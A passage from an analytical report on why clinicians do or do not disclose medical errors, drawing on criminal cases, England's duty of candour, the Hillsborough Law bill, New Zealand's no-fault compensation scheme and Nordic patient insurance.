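Bourne would keep investigations but make them less frightening. In Imperial College London's *Doctor complaints system could risk the health of patients and doctors*, about a follow-up study, he recommends time limits and a more open, less adversarial process. The researchers also want suspension to be a last resort. In the decision rule, these changes would reduce the loss that follows disclosure, as a cap on damages would in a lawsuit.

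### Hadiza Bawa-Garba and RaDonda Vaught

Two criminal cases have probably done more than any survey to shape what clinicians believe about admitting errors.

Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England. In 2011 she treated Jack Adcock, a six-year-old boy who died of sepsis after she failed to recognise how ill he was. She was covering for absent colleagues that day, and a computer failure delayed his blood results. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence. A tribunal later suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

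Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her written reflections against her. British trainees write about their mistakes in a portfolio to learn from them, and some doctors said publicly that they would stop writing honestly. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said that her portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. The General Medical Council said it did not ask for reflective notes when investigating doctors, although a court still could.

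RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. In December 2017 she meant to give a sedative to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient awaiting a scan. Instead, she took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing, from a dispensing cabinet and gave it to Murphey, who died. Vaught promptly told hospital staff what she had done. The hospital fired her, and its doctors did not mention the vecuronium when they reported the death to the county medical examiner. An anonymous tip brought in federal inspectors the following year.

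State health officials at first decided not to discipline Vaught but later changed their minds. The nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Prosecutors argued that she had ignored several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and charged her for the drug error, not for reporting it. Many nurses still concluded that she had lost everything because she was honest. The American Nurses Association warned that prosecuting errors could discourage people from reporting them. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law that protects health workers from prosecution for most errors in care.

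Most claims about how either case affected reporting are opinion. Good counts of incident reports from before and after the verdicts are hard to find, and counts of conversations with patients are even harder. Both cases concern what clinicians told colleagues, supervisors or investigators, not patients.

Even if prosecutions are rare, they could weigh heavily on a clinician's decision. The invented clinician from earlier expected a loss of 3 from silence and 6 from disclosure. If this clinician believes that disclosure adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a criminal conviction, and counts a conviction as a loss of 30,000, the expected loss from disclosure rises by 3, to 9. A clinician who has just watched a colleague's trial on the news may put the chance of conviction much higher.

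### England's duty of candour

Lawmakers can also penalise silence about errors without changing the penalty for admitting them. England did this after an inquiry into Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, where managers had sidelined staff who raised concerns about poor care. English hospitals have had a statutory duty of candour since November 2014, and the government extended it to other registered care providers in 2015.

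The duty applies when an unintended or unexpected incident in a patient's care causes death or at least moderate harm. The hospital must tell the patient or family in person as soon as it reasonably can, explain what it knows, apologise, and follow up in writing. In the painkiller example, the hospital would have to tell the patient who spent two days in intensive care, but it would have no statutory duty to tell the one who received the same double dose and only slept through the afternoon.

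The statutory duty to disclose harm falls on the organisation, although Elliott says the legislation obliges doctors as well. Doctors and nurses have a professional duty to be candid, which their licensing bodies enforce. A nurse who hides the 20 mg from everyone therefore risks their licence if someone finds out, while the hospital may not know it has anything to disclose.

Failing to notify a patient is a criminal offence for the hospital, but prosecutions have been rare and fines small. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, brought its first prosecution in 2020, nearly six years after the duty began. University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust admitted that it had not promptly explained and apologised for what happened to a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy. The court fined it £1,600 and ordered it to pay about £11,000 in costs and charges.

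That may be because hospitals mostly comply, or because inspectors rarely find out when they don't. To measure compliance, researchers would need to find harmful incidents independently, for example by reading patients' notes, and then ask the families what the hospital told them. The government began a review of the duty in December 2023. In a later debate (Parallel Parliament, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Debate*), an MP said that "question marks remain over the success of its implementation".

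### When a penalty for silence works

A duty of candour adds an expected penalty for silence, equal to the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the silence. Disclosure becomes the safer choice for the invented clinician only if this expected penalty exceeds 3.

| Chance that someone discovers the silence | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 6 |
| 10% | More than 30 |
| 2% | More than 150 |
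| 0.5% | More than 600 |

A mild reprimand could be enough to deter a clinician from hiding an error that several colleagues saw, but if only one nurse knows about it, even the threat of losing a career may not be. Raising the chance of discovery from 2% to 10%, perhaps by checking drug records against patients' notes, would deter concealment as much as making the penalty five times harsher.

A harsh penalty can also discourage clinicians from disclosing an error late. Suppose the penalty is 200 and the chance of discovery is 2%. Silence now has an expected loss of 7 and disclosure still has one of 6, so a clinician who thinks it through tells the patient at once. But one who panics and says nothing for a month has already broken the duty. Confessing then would bring a loss of 206, the 200 penalty plus the 6 from disclosure, while continued silence would still have an expected loss of 7.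 A regulator could avoid this by treating clinicians who come forward late much more leniently than those who get caught.

In England, the penalty for failing to disclose an error often falls on the hospital, while individual clinicians decide whether to disclose it. A fine on the hospital doesn't affect a nurse unless the hospital responds by disciplining staff, and the nurse may then hide the error from the hospital as well.

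The duty probably helps most when a clinician wants to speak and a manager objects. In England, the American nurse whose manager lectured her for telling a family about an error could have replied that the law required the hospital to tell them, provided the harm was serious enough. The decision rule leaves out this effect because it treats disclosure as one person's choice.

### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

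A bill now before the UK Parliament would, according to the law firm Capsticks, impose on individuals for the first time a statutory duty of candour backed by criminal sanctions. People often call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool football fans, after which the police covered up their own mistakes. The bill covers NHS organisations as well as police forces and government departments.

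The House of Commons unanimously approved the bill on 14 July 2026 (Lawless, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, 2026). It had reached the House of Lords by 16 July, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). Lawless expected the Lords to approve it within weeks, but PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) still described it as a bill on 29 October.

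The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) set out the new duty, under which officials would have to come forward if they believed their actions might be relevant to a public inquiry or a coroner's investigation. Officials directed to help would have to give the relevant information and correct any mistakes in it, without favouring their own position. Anyone who deliberately broke the duty in order to obstruct an investigation could go to prison for up to two years, and someone who was reckless could face the same penalty in some circumstances.

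This duty is to investigators, not patients. A nurse who never told the surviving patient about the 20 mg would not break it, because there is no inquest when a patient recovers. The legal charity Public Law Project, in its *Public Office Bill HoC Report Briefing* (January 2026), urged Parliament to extend the duty to complaints handled by ombudsmen and inspectorates, which are easier for victims to use. The July version of the bill does not do this directly, but it would let the government extend the duty to other kinds of investigation later.

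Even after a death, the duty depends on someone noticing that something went wrong. A coroner investigates a death if they suspect that its cause was unknown, violent or unnatural. If the patient stopped breathing overnight and the doctors attributed this to illness, the coroner might never open an investigation, and the nurse would have no one to notify.

The bill would also require every public authority to adopt a code of ethics that includes duties of candour, and to tell its staff what happens if they break it. An NHS hospital could use its code to discipline staff who hide errors in ordinary conversations with patients. But if the hospital also suspends people who admit errors, its staff will still have to guess whether admitting an error is riskier than hiding it.

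## No-fault compensation in New Zealand

New Zealand has barred almost all lawsuits over medical injury since 1974, so a doctor there who admits an error is very unlikely to be sued. Doctors can still face complaints and discipline, although in 2005 Parliament closed one of the routes by which an error could reach a disciplinary body. If clinicians stay silent because they fear penalties, those in New Zealand should be unusually open with patients, and should have become more open after 2005.

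Researchers have counted compensation claims in detail, but they have seldom checked how many patients learned of an error.

### Giving up the right to sue

The scheme grew out of a royal commission on injured workers. In 1967 the commission called suing for injuries a lottery and found that running the system used up more than 40% of the money that went into it (Todd, 2011, *Treatment Injury in New Zealand*). Parliament replaced lawsuits with public insurance against all kinds of accidents, which the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) now runs. The insurance covers treatment, rehabilitation and 80% of lost earnings up to a cap, and it provides a lump sum for permanent impairment but nothing for pain and suffering.

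Patients cannot opt out of the scheme to keep their right to sue, and they do not regain it by failing to claim.

The exception for exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, has narrowed. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, allowed for them in a bad case of medical negligence. In 2010 the new Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Couch v. Attorney-General*, so even gross negligence is no longer enough. A nurse who misreads a label and draws up 20 mg of painkiller instead of 10 has little reason to fear such a suit.

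Patients had brought few malpractice suits against New Zealand doctors before the no-fault scheme began in 1974, according to *Compensation for medical injury in New Zealand* (Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues, 2002). The ban on suits therefore removed a threat that most doctors had hardly faced. Comparing doctors' candour before and after the ban would show little about the effect of that threat, even if somebody had measured candour at the time.

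### How a patient claims

The patient lodges a claim with ACC, often with a clinician's help. ACC then decides whether the scheme covers the injury, and if it needs expert advice, it appoints the expert itself. It must give written reasons for declining a claim. The patient can ask an independent reviewer to look at the decision and then appeal to the courts. In 2009 the median claim took 37 days.

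A patient qualifies only if treatment caused an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment. This excludes surgical incisions and harm caused wholly or substantially by the patient's underlying illness. The patient who spent two days in intensive care after the double dose would very probably qualify, and so would the patient who reacted badly to the correct dose, because neither injury was an ordinary consequence of treatment. ACC can pay both without asking whether anyone made an error.

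Missed diagnoses are harder to claim for. The man in the Harvard study whose doctor kept reassuring him while his bowel cancer spread, for example, would have to show that proper care would have prevented some of the damage the cancer did. Todd thinks that such a patient will probably have to show negligence, although the law no longer formally requires it. Manning (2024), in *Plus ça change, plus c’est la même chose*, finds that courts have let ideas of negligence back into the test and that these are becoming entrenched. A doctor who supports such a claim may therefore still have to concede a mistake. Patients are also least likely to discover this kind of error for themselves.

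### Where complaints go

Some New Zealanders worried that no-fault compensation meant no accountability. The government responded in the 1990s by creating the Health and Disability Commissioner, as the Commonwealth Fund's *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand* (2006) explains. A patient can claim from ACC, complain to the Commissioner, or do both.

The Commissioner enforces a code of patients' rights. After investigating a complaint, the Commissioner can give an opinion on whether the clinician breached the code and recommend a remedy. Serious cases go to a separate official, the Director of Proceedings, who can bring them before a disciplinary tribunal or a human rights tribunal. The human rights tribunal can award damages, for example for humiliation, but not compensation for an injury that ACC covers.

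Hiding an error can breach the code. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Disclosure of harm following an adverse event* (2023), a draft statement for doctors, bases the duty to disclose partly on the patient's right to be fully informed. The Health and Disability Commissioner's *Whether harmed or not* holds that patients have a right to know even about critical incidents that did them no physical harm. On that view, clinicians should tell a patient about a double dose even if it only made the patient sleep through the afternoon.

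### The 2005 reform

Between 1992 and 2005, New Zealand's "no-fault" scheme made some patients prove fault. To get compensation, a patient had to show either medical mishap or medical error. Medical mishap was a rare and severe consequence of treatment that staff had given properly. "Rare" meant occurring in no more than 1% of cases, and "severe" meant death, more than 14 days in hospital or more than 28 days of significant disability. The law defined medical error as a failure of reasonable care and skill. ACC had to report every finding of error to the clinician's professional body and to the Commissioner.

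Under these rules, the patient who received the double dose could not have claimed for a mishap, because the staff had not given the treatment properly. The patient would have had to prove error. A nurse who helped by confirming the 20 mg dose would have supplied the evidence for a report to their own regulator.

Ruth Dyson, the minister for ACC, announced the reform in March 2004. Luntz (2004) reproduces her statement in *Medical treatment no-fault*. She said the existing rules made health professionals reluctant to take part in claims, and predicted that under the new rules they would be more willing to discuss injuries and learn from them. The reform took effect on 1 July 2005.

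| | 1992 to June 2005 | Since July 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits for compensation | Barred | Barred |
| Injuries that qualify | Those due to medical error, or to a rare and severe mishap | Those due to treatment, unless a necessary part or ordinary consequence of it |
| What ACC must report | Every finding of error | A risk of harm to the public |
| Who receives the report | The professional body and the Commissioner | The authority responsible for patient safety |

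Patients could not sue for compensation before or after the 2005 reform, so a change in the risk of lawsuits cannot explain any later change in candour. The reform is therefore about as close as any country has come to testing the effect of the professional penalty alone.

One problem with the test is that the old penalty was rare. By Todd's figures, patients made fewer than 3,000 claims a year, ACC accepted 40% of them, and 14% of the accepted claims rested on error, which gives fewer than 170 findings of error a year across all the health professions. Scoop's *Low rates of medical misadventure claims for GPs* reports that ACC accepted only 163 claims of error against general practitioners in eight years. Complaints were much more common. A thesis, *The complaints and disciplinary process in New Zealand* (2005), reports that about 5.7% of doctors received one each year. The reform left the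 risk of complaints in place, so it may have removed only a small part of what doctors had to fear, unless they overestimated how common findings of error were.

ACC also continued to send reports. From July 2005 to June 2010 it sent 1,661 notifications of a risk to the public, or about 330 a year, roughly twice the earlier number of error findings. Wrong doses were a common reason. But most of the system for handling these notifications is meant to make hospitals safer. ACC informs the Director-General of Health about the most serious events and contacts a registration body only in rare cases, when expert advice raises serious doubts about someone's competence. The NZ Herald also reports that ACC questioned a doctor's competence in few of its reports to the Medical Council.

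Around the time the professional penalty became smaller, many more injuries also began to qualify for compensation, and the Medical Council was preparing new guidance on telling patients about harm. Scoop published a consultation draft of the guidance in 2004. If New Zealand doctors did become more open in 2005 or 2006, some may have been following their regulator's advice rather than reacting to the smaller penalty.

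### Claims before and after

Todd reports 1,434 medical injury claims in the last year of the old rules and 5,210 in 2009–10. He describes these as claims that patients lodged, but they are probably claims that ACC accepted, because his figures for 2008–09 and 2009–10 are close to ACC's later figures for accepted claims and far below its figures for decided claims. The table includes some of the figures from ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2025), which covers the whole period since the reform.

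| Year of decision | Claims decided | Claims accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3,601 | 2,047 | 57% |
| 2009/10 | 8,497 | 5,093 | 60% |
| 2014/15 | 12,634 | 8,062 | 64% |
| 2019/20 | 16,610 | 11,340 | 68% |
| 2024/25 | 23,838 | 17,768 | 75% |

ACC declined about 71% of claims in the last year of the old rules, according to Todd. Andrew complains that ACC saves money by reading the law narrowly and declines around 37% of treatment injury claims. The 37% figure was about right for several years after the reform, but the rate had fallen to about 25% by 2024/25.

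Claims may have grown because clinicians stopped worrying about findings of error and began to help their patients claim. The NZ Herald quotes medical experts who saw the higher numbers as a sign that the health sector was leaving behind a culture of "blame and shame". ACC's spokesman, Laurie Edwards, instead attributed the growth to a lower threshold for cover and said people were claiming for things they would not have bothered with before.

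Edwards's explanation is probably enough for the first few years. In *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006) thought the reform might triple the number of eligible patients. If it did, and each eligible patient was as likely to claim as before, 1,434 accepted claims would have become about 4,300. The actual figure five years later was about 20% higher than that, so on these assumptions a change in clinicians' behaviour would explain little of the increase. Todd also cites Ken Oliphant's study of the reform, *Beyond Misadventure*, which found that most of the rise in the first year came from claims for treatment costs alone. Those claims are mostly for minor injuries that would have failed the old test of severity.

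Wider eligibility explains the later growth less well, because accepted claims more than tripled again between 2009/10 and 2024/25 while the statutory test changed little. The population grew and hospitals treated more people. ACC may also have come to accept more of the common complications, as Todd had warned could happen. Clinicians' help with claims probably mattered too. According to the NZ Herald, both ACC and the public hospitals encouraged staff to fill in claim forms.

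### Helping with a claim and admitting an error

Even if doctors now help many more patients to claim, they are not necessarily disclosing more errors. A doctor who helps with a claim is telling the patient that treatment injured them, which is very useful to a patient who would otherwise have blamed the illness. But common reasons for accepted claims include wound infections, allergic reactions, bruising and pressure ulcers. Patients can see most of these injuries themselves, and many of them happen without anyone making a mistake.

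Even when there was an error, the claim does not have to mention it. A doctor could help the patient in the painkiller example claim for "slowed breathing after an opioid", and ACC could accept that treatment caused the injury and that it was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment. The patient would then receive compensation without being told about the 20 mg.

Under the old rules, that patient could have received compensation only if ACC found an error, and would then have learned of it. Todd points out that ACC no longer collects detailed information about the causes of injuries and leaves questions of blame to the authorities it notifies. The reform may therefore have made clinicians more willing to talk about injuries while removing one way for patients to find out about errors, but claim numbers cannot show which effect was larger.

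### Patients who never claimed

Before the reform, hardly any eligible patients claimed. Doctors reviewing 6,579 hospital records from 1998 had found 850 adverse events and judged that 210 of them met the scheme's criteria. Bismark and colleagues searched ACC's database for the same patients and found that only six of the 210 events (2.9%) had led to a claim. ACC had been more generous than the reviewers and had accepted ten claims from patients in the sample, which would put the rate at 4.8%. Davis and colleagues found a similar rate in the Auckland region in 1995, about one claim for every twenty qualifying injuries.

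Researchers had found similar rates in New York, Utah and Colorado, where patients have to sue. In New Zealand a claim is simple and few claimants use a lawyer, so the cost and trouble of a lawsuit cannot be the main reason so few injured patients seek compensation.

Bismark and colleagues suggest, first, that many patients did not know their care had injured them. They also write that the old test of medical error had "almost certainly inhibited disclosure". That is a reasonable guess, but their data cannot confirm it, because the records did not show what anyone had told the patients.

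Some patients who knew about their injury probably had little reason to claim. Hospital care was free, and half of the successful claimants had received NZ$4,305 or less by the time of the study. Retired people had no earnings to replace, and patients over 65 were much less likely to claim than younger adults. Patients from the poorest areas, and Māori and Pacific patients, were also less likely to claim. They may have heard less from their doctors or found the system harder to use.

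The estimate is probably also a little low. For some reason there were a third fewer claims in 1998 than the average for the surrounding years, and ACC handled most hospital falls as ordinary accidents.

That figure is certainly too low for the present scheme. ACC received an average of 1,717 claims a year for injuries between 1997 and 2001, and in 2024/25 it decided about fourteen times as many. Even after allowing for population growth, and assuming that three times as many injuries now qualify, an eligible patient is probably several times more likely to claim than in the 1990s. More patients must know that treatment injured them, and many of them probably heard it from a clinician. Repeating Bismark and colleagues' study with recent records, and asking the patients what staff had told them, would show how many were also told about an error.

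### What hospitals and patients report

The most direct evidence on disclosure comes from Malcolm and Barnett (2007), in *Disclosure of treatment injury in New Zealand's no-fault compensation system*. They sent a detailed questionnaire to all 21 district health boards, which ran the public hospitals, and 90% replied. They then interviewed the chief clinical advisers and quality managers of 11 boards at length by telephone.

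Most boards had a disclosure policy or were writing one. They reported a high level of disclosure, even when the harm had been preventable. By contrast, risk managers at the American hospitals that Lamb and colleagues surveyed were much less likely to disclose preventable harm than other harm. All the New Zealand boards indicated that people now felt it was safer to disclose than not to, though not all front-line clinicians agreed.

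That disagreement matters because the front-line clinician is often the only person who knows about the error. Managers who say their hospital discloses preventable harm may be thinking only of the cases they heard about, and the nurse who drew up 20 mg decides whether they hear about that one. Malcolm and Barnett also relied on the boards' own accounts and had no comparable survey from before 2005. The word "now" suggests that managers thought the climate had improved, but they could have been thinking of the new policies as much as the new law.

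Later interviews with patients are less encouraging. In 2015 Jennifer Moore interviewed 56 injured patients and six parents of injured children, as well as hospital administrators, lawyers and ACC staff. She and Michelle Mello had expected these conversations to go well in a country without malpractice suits. *Improving reconciliation following medical injury* (Moore and Mello, 2017) reports that only 17 of the 62 patients and parents felt that the hospital had heard them.

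Several people described apologies that seemed forced. One patient thought a doctor had apologised only because she was under investigation, and a lawyer said that some doctors say sorry "only when jabbed by his boss, or the HDC" (the Health and Disability Commissioner). Another patient recalled the hospital saying "We're sorry you felt our care was disappointing", and decided never to go back. All the patients said that "I'm sorry" can sound insincere unless the speaker acknowledges the harm and accepts responsibility.

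That hospital's apology avoided admitting fault, as one drafted by an American defence lawyer might, even though there was almost no chance of a lawsuit. So the threat of a lawsuit cannot be the only reason hospitals avoid admitting fault.

These interviews cannot show how often New Zealand doctors hide errors. Moore and Mello included only people who had been through a hospital's disclosure process, which excludes patients who were never told. They recruited 44 of the 62 patients through a support group for ACC claimants, whose members may have had worse experiences than most. Only 19% of the patients had injuries that would have counted as medical error under the old rules, so many of the doctors may have had no error to admit.

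The Medical Council's 2023 draft suggests that doctors are still wary of disclosing harm. It lists fear of liability, loss of reputation and the possibility of a complaint among the reasons for their reluctance. It also advises them to consider apologising "without accepting liability", although New Zealand abolished most of that liability nearly fifty years earlier. The draft does not cite a survey of New Zealand doctors for its list of reasons, which may come from countries where patients can sue. A doctor who reads the draft could still conclude that an admission is legally dangerous.

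### Whether complaints have taken the place of lawsuits

No-fault compensation arguably makes little difference to how doctors feel about their errors. A complaint takes up their time, threatens their reputation and causes months of worry, whatever the Health and Disability Commissioner decides. Complaints are also common. The Commissioner's *Complaints to HDC involving doctors* estimates that 22% of practising doctors will receive one in a seven-year period. The 2005 thesis found that one in three doctors had received a complaint at some time, and that only 15% of complaints were upheld.

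Good surveys of how often New Zealand doctors tell patients about errors are hard to find, but Wayne Cunningham of the University of Otago surveyed doctors about complaints. Scoop's *Medical Complaints Don't Improve Patient Care* (2004) reports that 95% of his 971 respondents supported society's right to complain, but 89% did not believe most complaints were warranted. Doctors who think most complaints are unwarranted have some reason to expect an honest admission to be held against them.

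Making a complaint is also easier than filing a lawsuit. The invented clinician from earlier expected a loss of 6 from disclosure, based on a 10% chance of a claim and a loss of 60 if one was made. Suppose that in New Zealand a complaint would mean a loss of only 30, but a patient who learns of the error has a 20% chance of complaining. The expected loss is still 6. It would be lower only if complaints were less than twice as likely as lawsuits, or less than half as painful.

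Doctors helped more patients to claim after the rules changed, which is the best reply to this argument, since doctors who were as frightened as before would presumably have avoided the claims process. But the reform made it safe to help with a claim because the claim no longer had to include an admission of error. A doctor who tells a patient about the 20 mg can still end up before the Commissioner, just as in 2004. The same doctor could therefore fill in claim forms readily and still say as little as possible about mistakes.

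Clinicians in New Zealand show some of the same guarded behaviour even though patients there can hardly sue. This weakens the claim that fear of lawsuits in particular explains clinicians' silence about errors. It does much less to weaken the broader claim that fear of penalties explains it, because no New Zealand government has tried removing the risk of a complaint.

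## Patient injury insurance in the Nordic countries

Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Norway also compensate injured patients through insurance, without requiring them to prove negligence. Sweden went further than New Zealand in 2011, when it stopped giving clinicians formal warnings for their errors. A Swedish nurse who draws up 20 mg of a painkiller instead of 10 mg has very little to fear from a court, and less than before from a regulator.

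Nobody seems to have directly checked whether this makes Swedish clinicians more open with patients. Nordic researchers have detailed records of claims and incident reports, but neither shows what staff told the patient.

### How reviewers decide a claim

Until 1975, Swedish patients had to sue for compensation, and only about ten a year received any. Danzon (1994), in *The Swedish Patient Compensation System*, describes the obstacles. Courts wanted a probability of roughly 75–85% that the patient was right, compared with just over 50% in the United States. Patients struggled to find medical experts who would testify, and lawyers could not work for a share of the award.

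In 1975, the county councils that ran Sweden's hospitals agreed with a group of insurers to compensate injured patients voluntarily. The councils wanted to prevent a law that would make them liable for more injuries. Denmark passed a law modelled on the Swedish scheme in 1992. A statute replaced Sweden's voluntary agreement in 1997, according to Johansson (2010), in *The Swedish system for compensation of patient injuries*.

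Patients in Sweden claim compensation by filling in a simple form, free of charge. The insurer collects the medical records, and specialists in the relevant field review them. They first decide whether medical care probably caused the injury. If so, they consider whether an experienced specialist would have avoided it, either by carrying out the treatment better or by choosing a safer treatment that would also have met the patient's needs. With a few exceptions, patients receive compensation only for injuries that were avoidable in this sense.

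Patients can show that an injury was avoidable more easily than they can show negligence. A doctor who does what most colleagues would do is not negligent, but the patient can still qualify for compensation if a better doctor would have prevented the injury.

For *Beyond Negligence* (2008), Kachalia, Mello and colleagues interviewed people who run or work with the schemes in Sweden, Denmark and New Zealand to find out how such tests work in practice. *Administrative Compensation for Medical Injuries* (2011), a later report by three of the researchers, Mello, Kachalia and Studdert, includes an example from that study. An unconscious patient needs emergency surgery at a hospital that has never treated them. The surgeons wear latex gloves, as is customary. The patient turns out to have a latex allergy, which fewer than 1% of people have, and spends seven days on a ventilator.

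| | Does the patient qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | The staff followed normal practice and had no reason to suspect an allergy, so nobody was negligent |
| Sweden | Yes | Reviewers use everything they know by the time they decide the claim, and other gloves would have prevented the injury |
| Denmark | Yes | Reviewers use only what the staff could have known, so the injury was unavoidable, but it was rare and more severe than a patient should have to endure |

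Denmark makes an exception that allows compensation for unavoidable injuries if they are rare and severe. Sweden's exceptions for unavoidable injuries are narrower and cover equipment failures and severe infections caught in hospital.

The painkiller case is simpler. An experienced nurse would not have given twice the dose the doctor ordered, so the patient who spent two days in intensive care would qualify for compensation in both countries. The reviewers would not need hindsight to decide this.

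### How far the schemes are "no-fault"

Danzon argues that the Swedish scheme is no-fault for the doctor but not for the patient, who has to meet a test much like the one for negligence. In the scheme's early form, reviewers compared the treatment with customary care, and patients were not compensated for injuries from the normal risks of proper treatment or from most of the abnormal ones. Mello and colleagues see a much bigger difference between avoidability and negligence, and cite American research suggesting that about twice as many injuries would qualify under an avoidability test as under a negligence test.

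The test may have changed between the two accounts. The Commonwealth Fund's *Beyond Negligence*, a summary of the 2008 study, describes an avoidable injury as one that would not occur in the hands of the best practitioner, a far higher standard than customary care. The insurers have also varied in strictness, paying 55% of the claims they resolved up to mid-1986 but only 18% over the next five and a half years. According to Johansson, they later paid barely half.

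The avoidability test could help patients learn about errors. A New Zealand patient can receive compensation without anyone checking for a mistake, whereas in Sweden, a specialist who sees 20 mg recorded in the chart will probably notice the double dose. The patient may then hear about it from the insurer even if nobody on the ward mentioned it. But this can only happen if the nurse recorded the dose correctly and the patient suspected enough to file a claim. An accepted claim doesn't prove that anyone made an error, as the latex case shows.

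Finland and Norway have similar schemes. Finnish reviewers also compare a patient's care with what an experienced professional would have done. *Patterns of malpractice claims and compensation after surgical procedures*, a study of the Finnish patient insurance registry, found that about 6 in 1,000 surgical patients filed a claim and 2 in 1,000 received compensation. Norwegian patients have to show a failure in their care, but not that any individual was to blame. Norway's scheme at first covered only public providers.

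Patients in Sweden, Finland and Norway can generally sue even if the insurance covers their injury, but Danish patients generally cannot. By 1992, Swedish patients had filed more than 60,000 insurance claims but only 35 suits, of which they had won three and lost seven, with the rest undecided. Danzon warns against taking the small number of suits as a sign that patients are satisfied, because the insurance only has to offer them better prospects than a Swedish court to keep them from suing.

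### Separating compensation from discipline

When Danzon studied the Swedish scheme, a separate Medical Responsibility Board could reprimand or warn clinicians. The insurers and the board exchanged no information. Hospitals learned of claims against them but not which staff member was responsible. Their premiums did not depend on the number of claims.

Running costs took up 18% of the scheme's premiums, compared with about 60% in the American malpractice system. Admirers often credited the no-fault rule, an explanation Danzon considers a myth. In Danzon's account, the scheme was cheap to run because it did not try to deter errors, so clinicians had nothing to lose from a claim and no reason to fight it.

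Clinicians in Sweden and Denmark help patients claim compensation. Health care staff, sometimes including the doctor involved in the injury, help with an estimated 60–80% of Swedish claims. Danish doctors file about 15% of claims in their country themselves and assist with most of the others. Mello and colleagues report that people see the separation of compensation from discipline as an advantage because it encourages doctors to tell patients about their right to compensation.

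That is plausible, but it is based on 44 interviews from 2005 with people such as heads of the schemes, claims handlers and leaders of medical organisations. Many of them had reasons to view the schemes favourably, and the interviews did not measure how many patients had heard about an error.

Danzon also points out that patients whose doctors help them with a claim may be less likely to complain to the disciplinary board. This gives doctors a selfish reason to help patients who already know about their injury, but not necessarily to inform those who don't. Suppose 10% of patients complain after learning of an error, and help with a claim cuts this to 5%. If only 2% complain when staff say nothing, silence is still safer for a doctor who cares only about avoiding complaints.

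The disciplinary risk was small in any case. Danzon estimates that the board issued 80–120 warnings or reprimands a year for matters other than rudeness, about one for every twenty patients whom the insurers compensated. Sweden had about 24,000 doctors, so even if all these penalties had gone to doctors, about one doctor in 240 would have received one each year. But the board received roughly 1,400 complaints a year, and doctors may dread an investigation even if it rarely ends in a penalty.

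### Injuries that patients claimed for and hospitals did not report

Administrators told Mello and colleagues that about 10% of injured patients file a claim, compared with 2–3% in the United States. In *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty are filed*, Magnéli, Unbeck and colleagues (2019) searched the records of 1,998 Swedish hip replacement patients for injuries and compared them with the insurer's files. They found that only 8% of the major preventable injuries had led to a claim, which suggests that the administrators' estimate is roughly right.

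As in New Zealand, some patients who did not claim may not have known that their injury was preventable, and others probably saw little point in claiming. Öhrn, Elfström and colleagues (2012), in *What can we learn from patient claims?*, found that orthopaedic patients in their thirties filed claims after 3.9% of hospital stays, and patients over 80 after 0.4%. One possible reason is that older patients have no lost earnings to recover, but they may also have had simpler operations.

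An earlier study by Öhrn and colleagues, *Reporting of Sentinel Events in Swedish Hospitals* (2011), compared 113 patient claims over deaths or serious injuries with hospitals' reports. Swedish hospitals had to report such cases to the National Board of Health and Welfare, their supervisor at the time. They had reported only 20% of the 113, according to Kavanagh and Cormier (2023) in *Patient safety in primary care*.

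Infections account for part of the gap. Nineteen of the claims concerned infections from health care that had left the patient permanently disabled, and the hospitals had reported none of them. Staff may have considered infections ordinary complications. But the hospitals had reported only about a quarter of the other 94 cases.

This is not evidence that staff kept the injuries from their patients. All 113 patients, or their families, knew enough to file a claim, and staff may well have helped many of them do so. Front-line staff also might not have had a say in the reporting. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, a study of Swedish incident investigations, explains that an organisation's chief medical officer generally decided whether to report an event to the authority. A surgeon could therefore have fully informed a patient about an injury that the chief medical officer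 did not report.

The study also can't show how many patients never learned of a serious injury, because it started from claims.

Swedish doctors also leave injuries out of records that have nothing to do with discipline. *Adverse events in spine surgery in Sweden* (Öhrn, Olai and colleagues, 2011) examined 182 claims after spinal operations. The national spine register, which tracks the results of surgery, listed only 74 of the 210 complications in these claims. About a third of the patients were missing from the register, so poor record-keeping probably explains much of the gap.

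### Denmark's protection for staff who report

In 2003 the Danish parliament unanimously passed a law to get more errors reported. Since January 2004, front-line hospital staff have had to report adverse events. According to the wording quoted by the Health Foundation, a British charity, a report must not lead to disciplinary action by the employer, measures by the National Board of Health or criminal sanctions in the courts.

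The protection applies only to the consequences of reporting. If a Danish nurse reports the 20 mg dose, the hospital can't discipline the nurse for reporting it. But if the nurse tells the patient and the patient complains, this protection doesn't help. The law therefore makes it safer to tell the hospital about an error but barely changes the risk of telling the patient.

Danish staff filed 5,740 reports in the first twelve months of a new reporting system, according to Anhoej and Pedersen in *The Danish patient safety experience*, but Danish researchers later estimated that only about 4% of incidents reached the national database. Staff's reasons for not reporting included being busy or tired and finding the forms difficult. In Sweden, a record review at one hospital for 2009 to 2012 found that staff had reported 6.3% of adverse events, according to Westgard's summary on a quality control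 blog. Staff may not have recognised that anything had gone wrong in some of the other cases.

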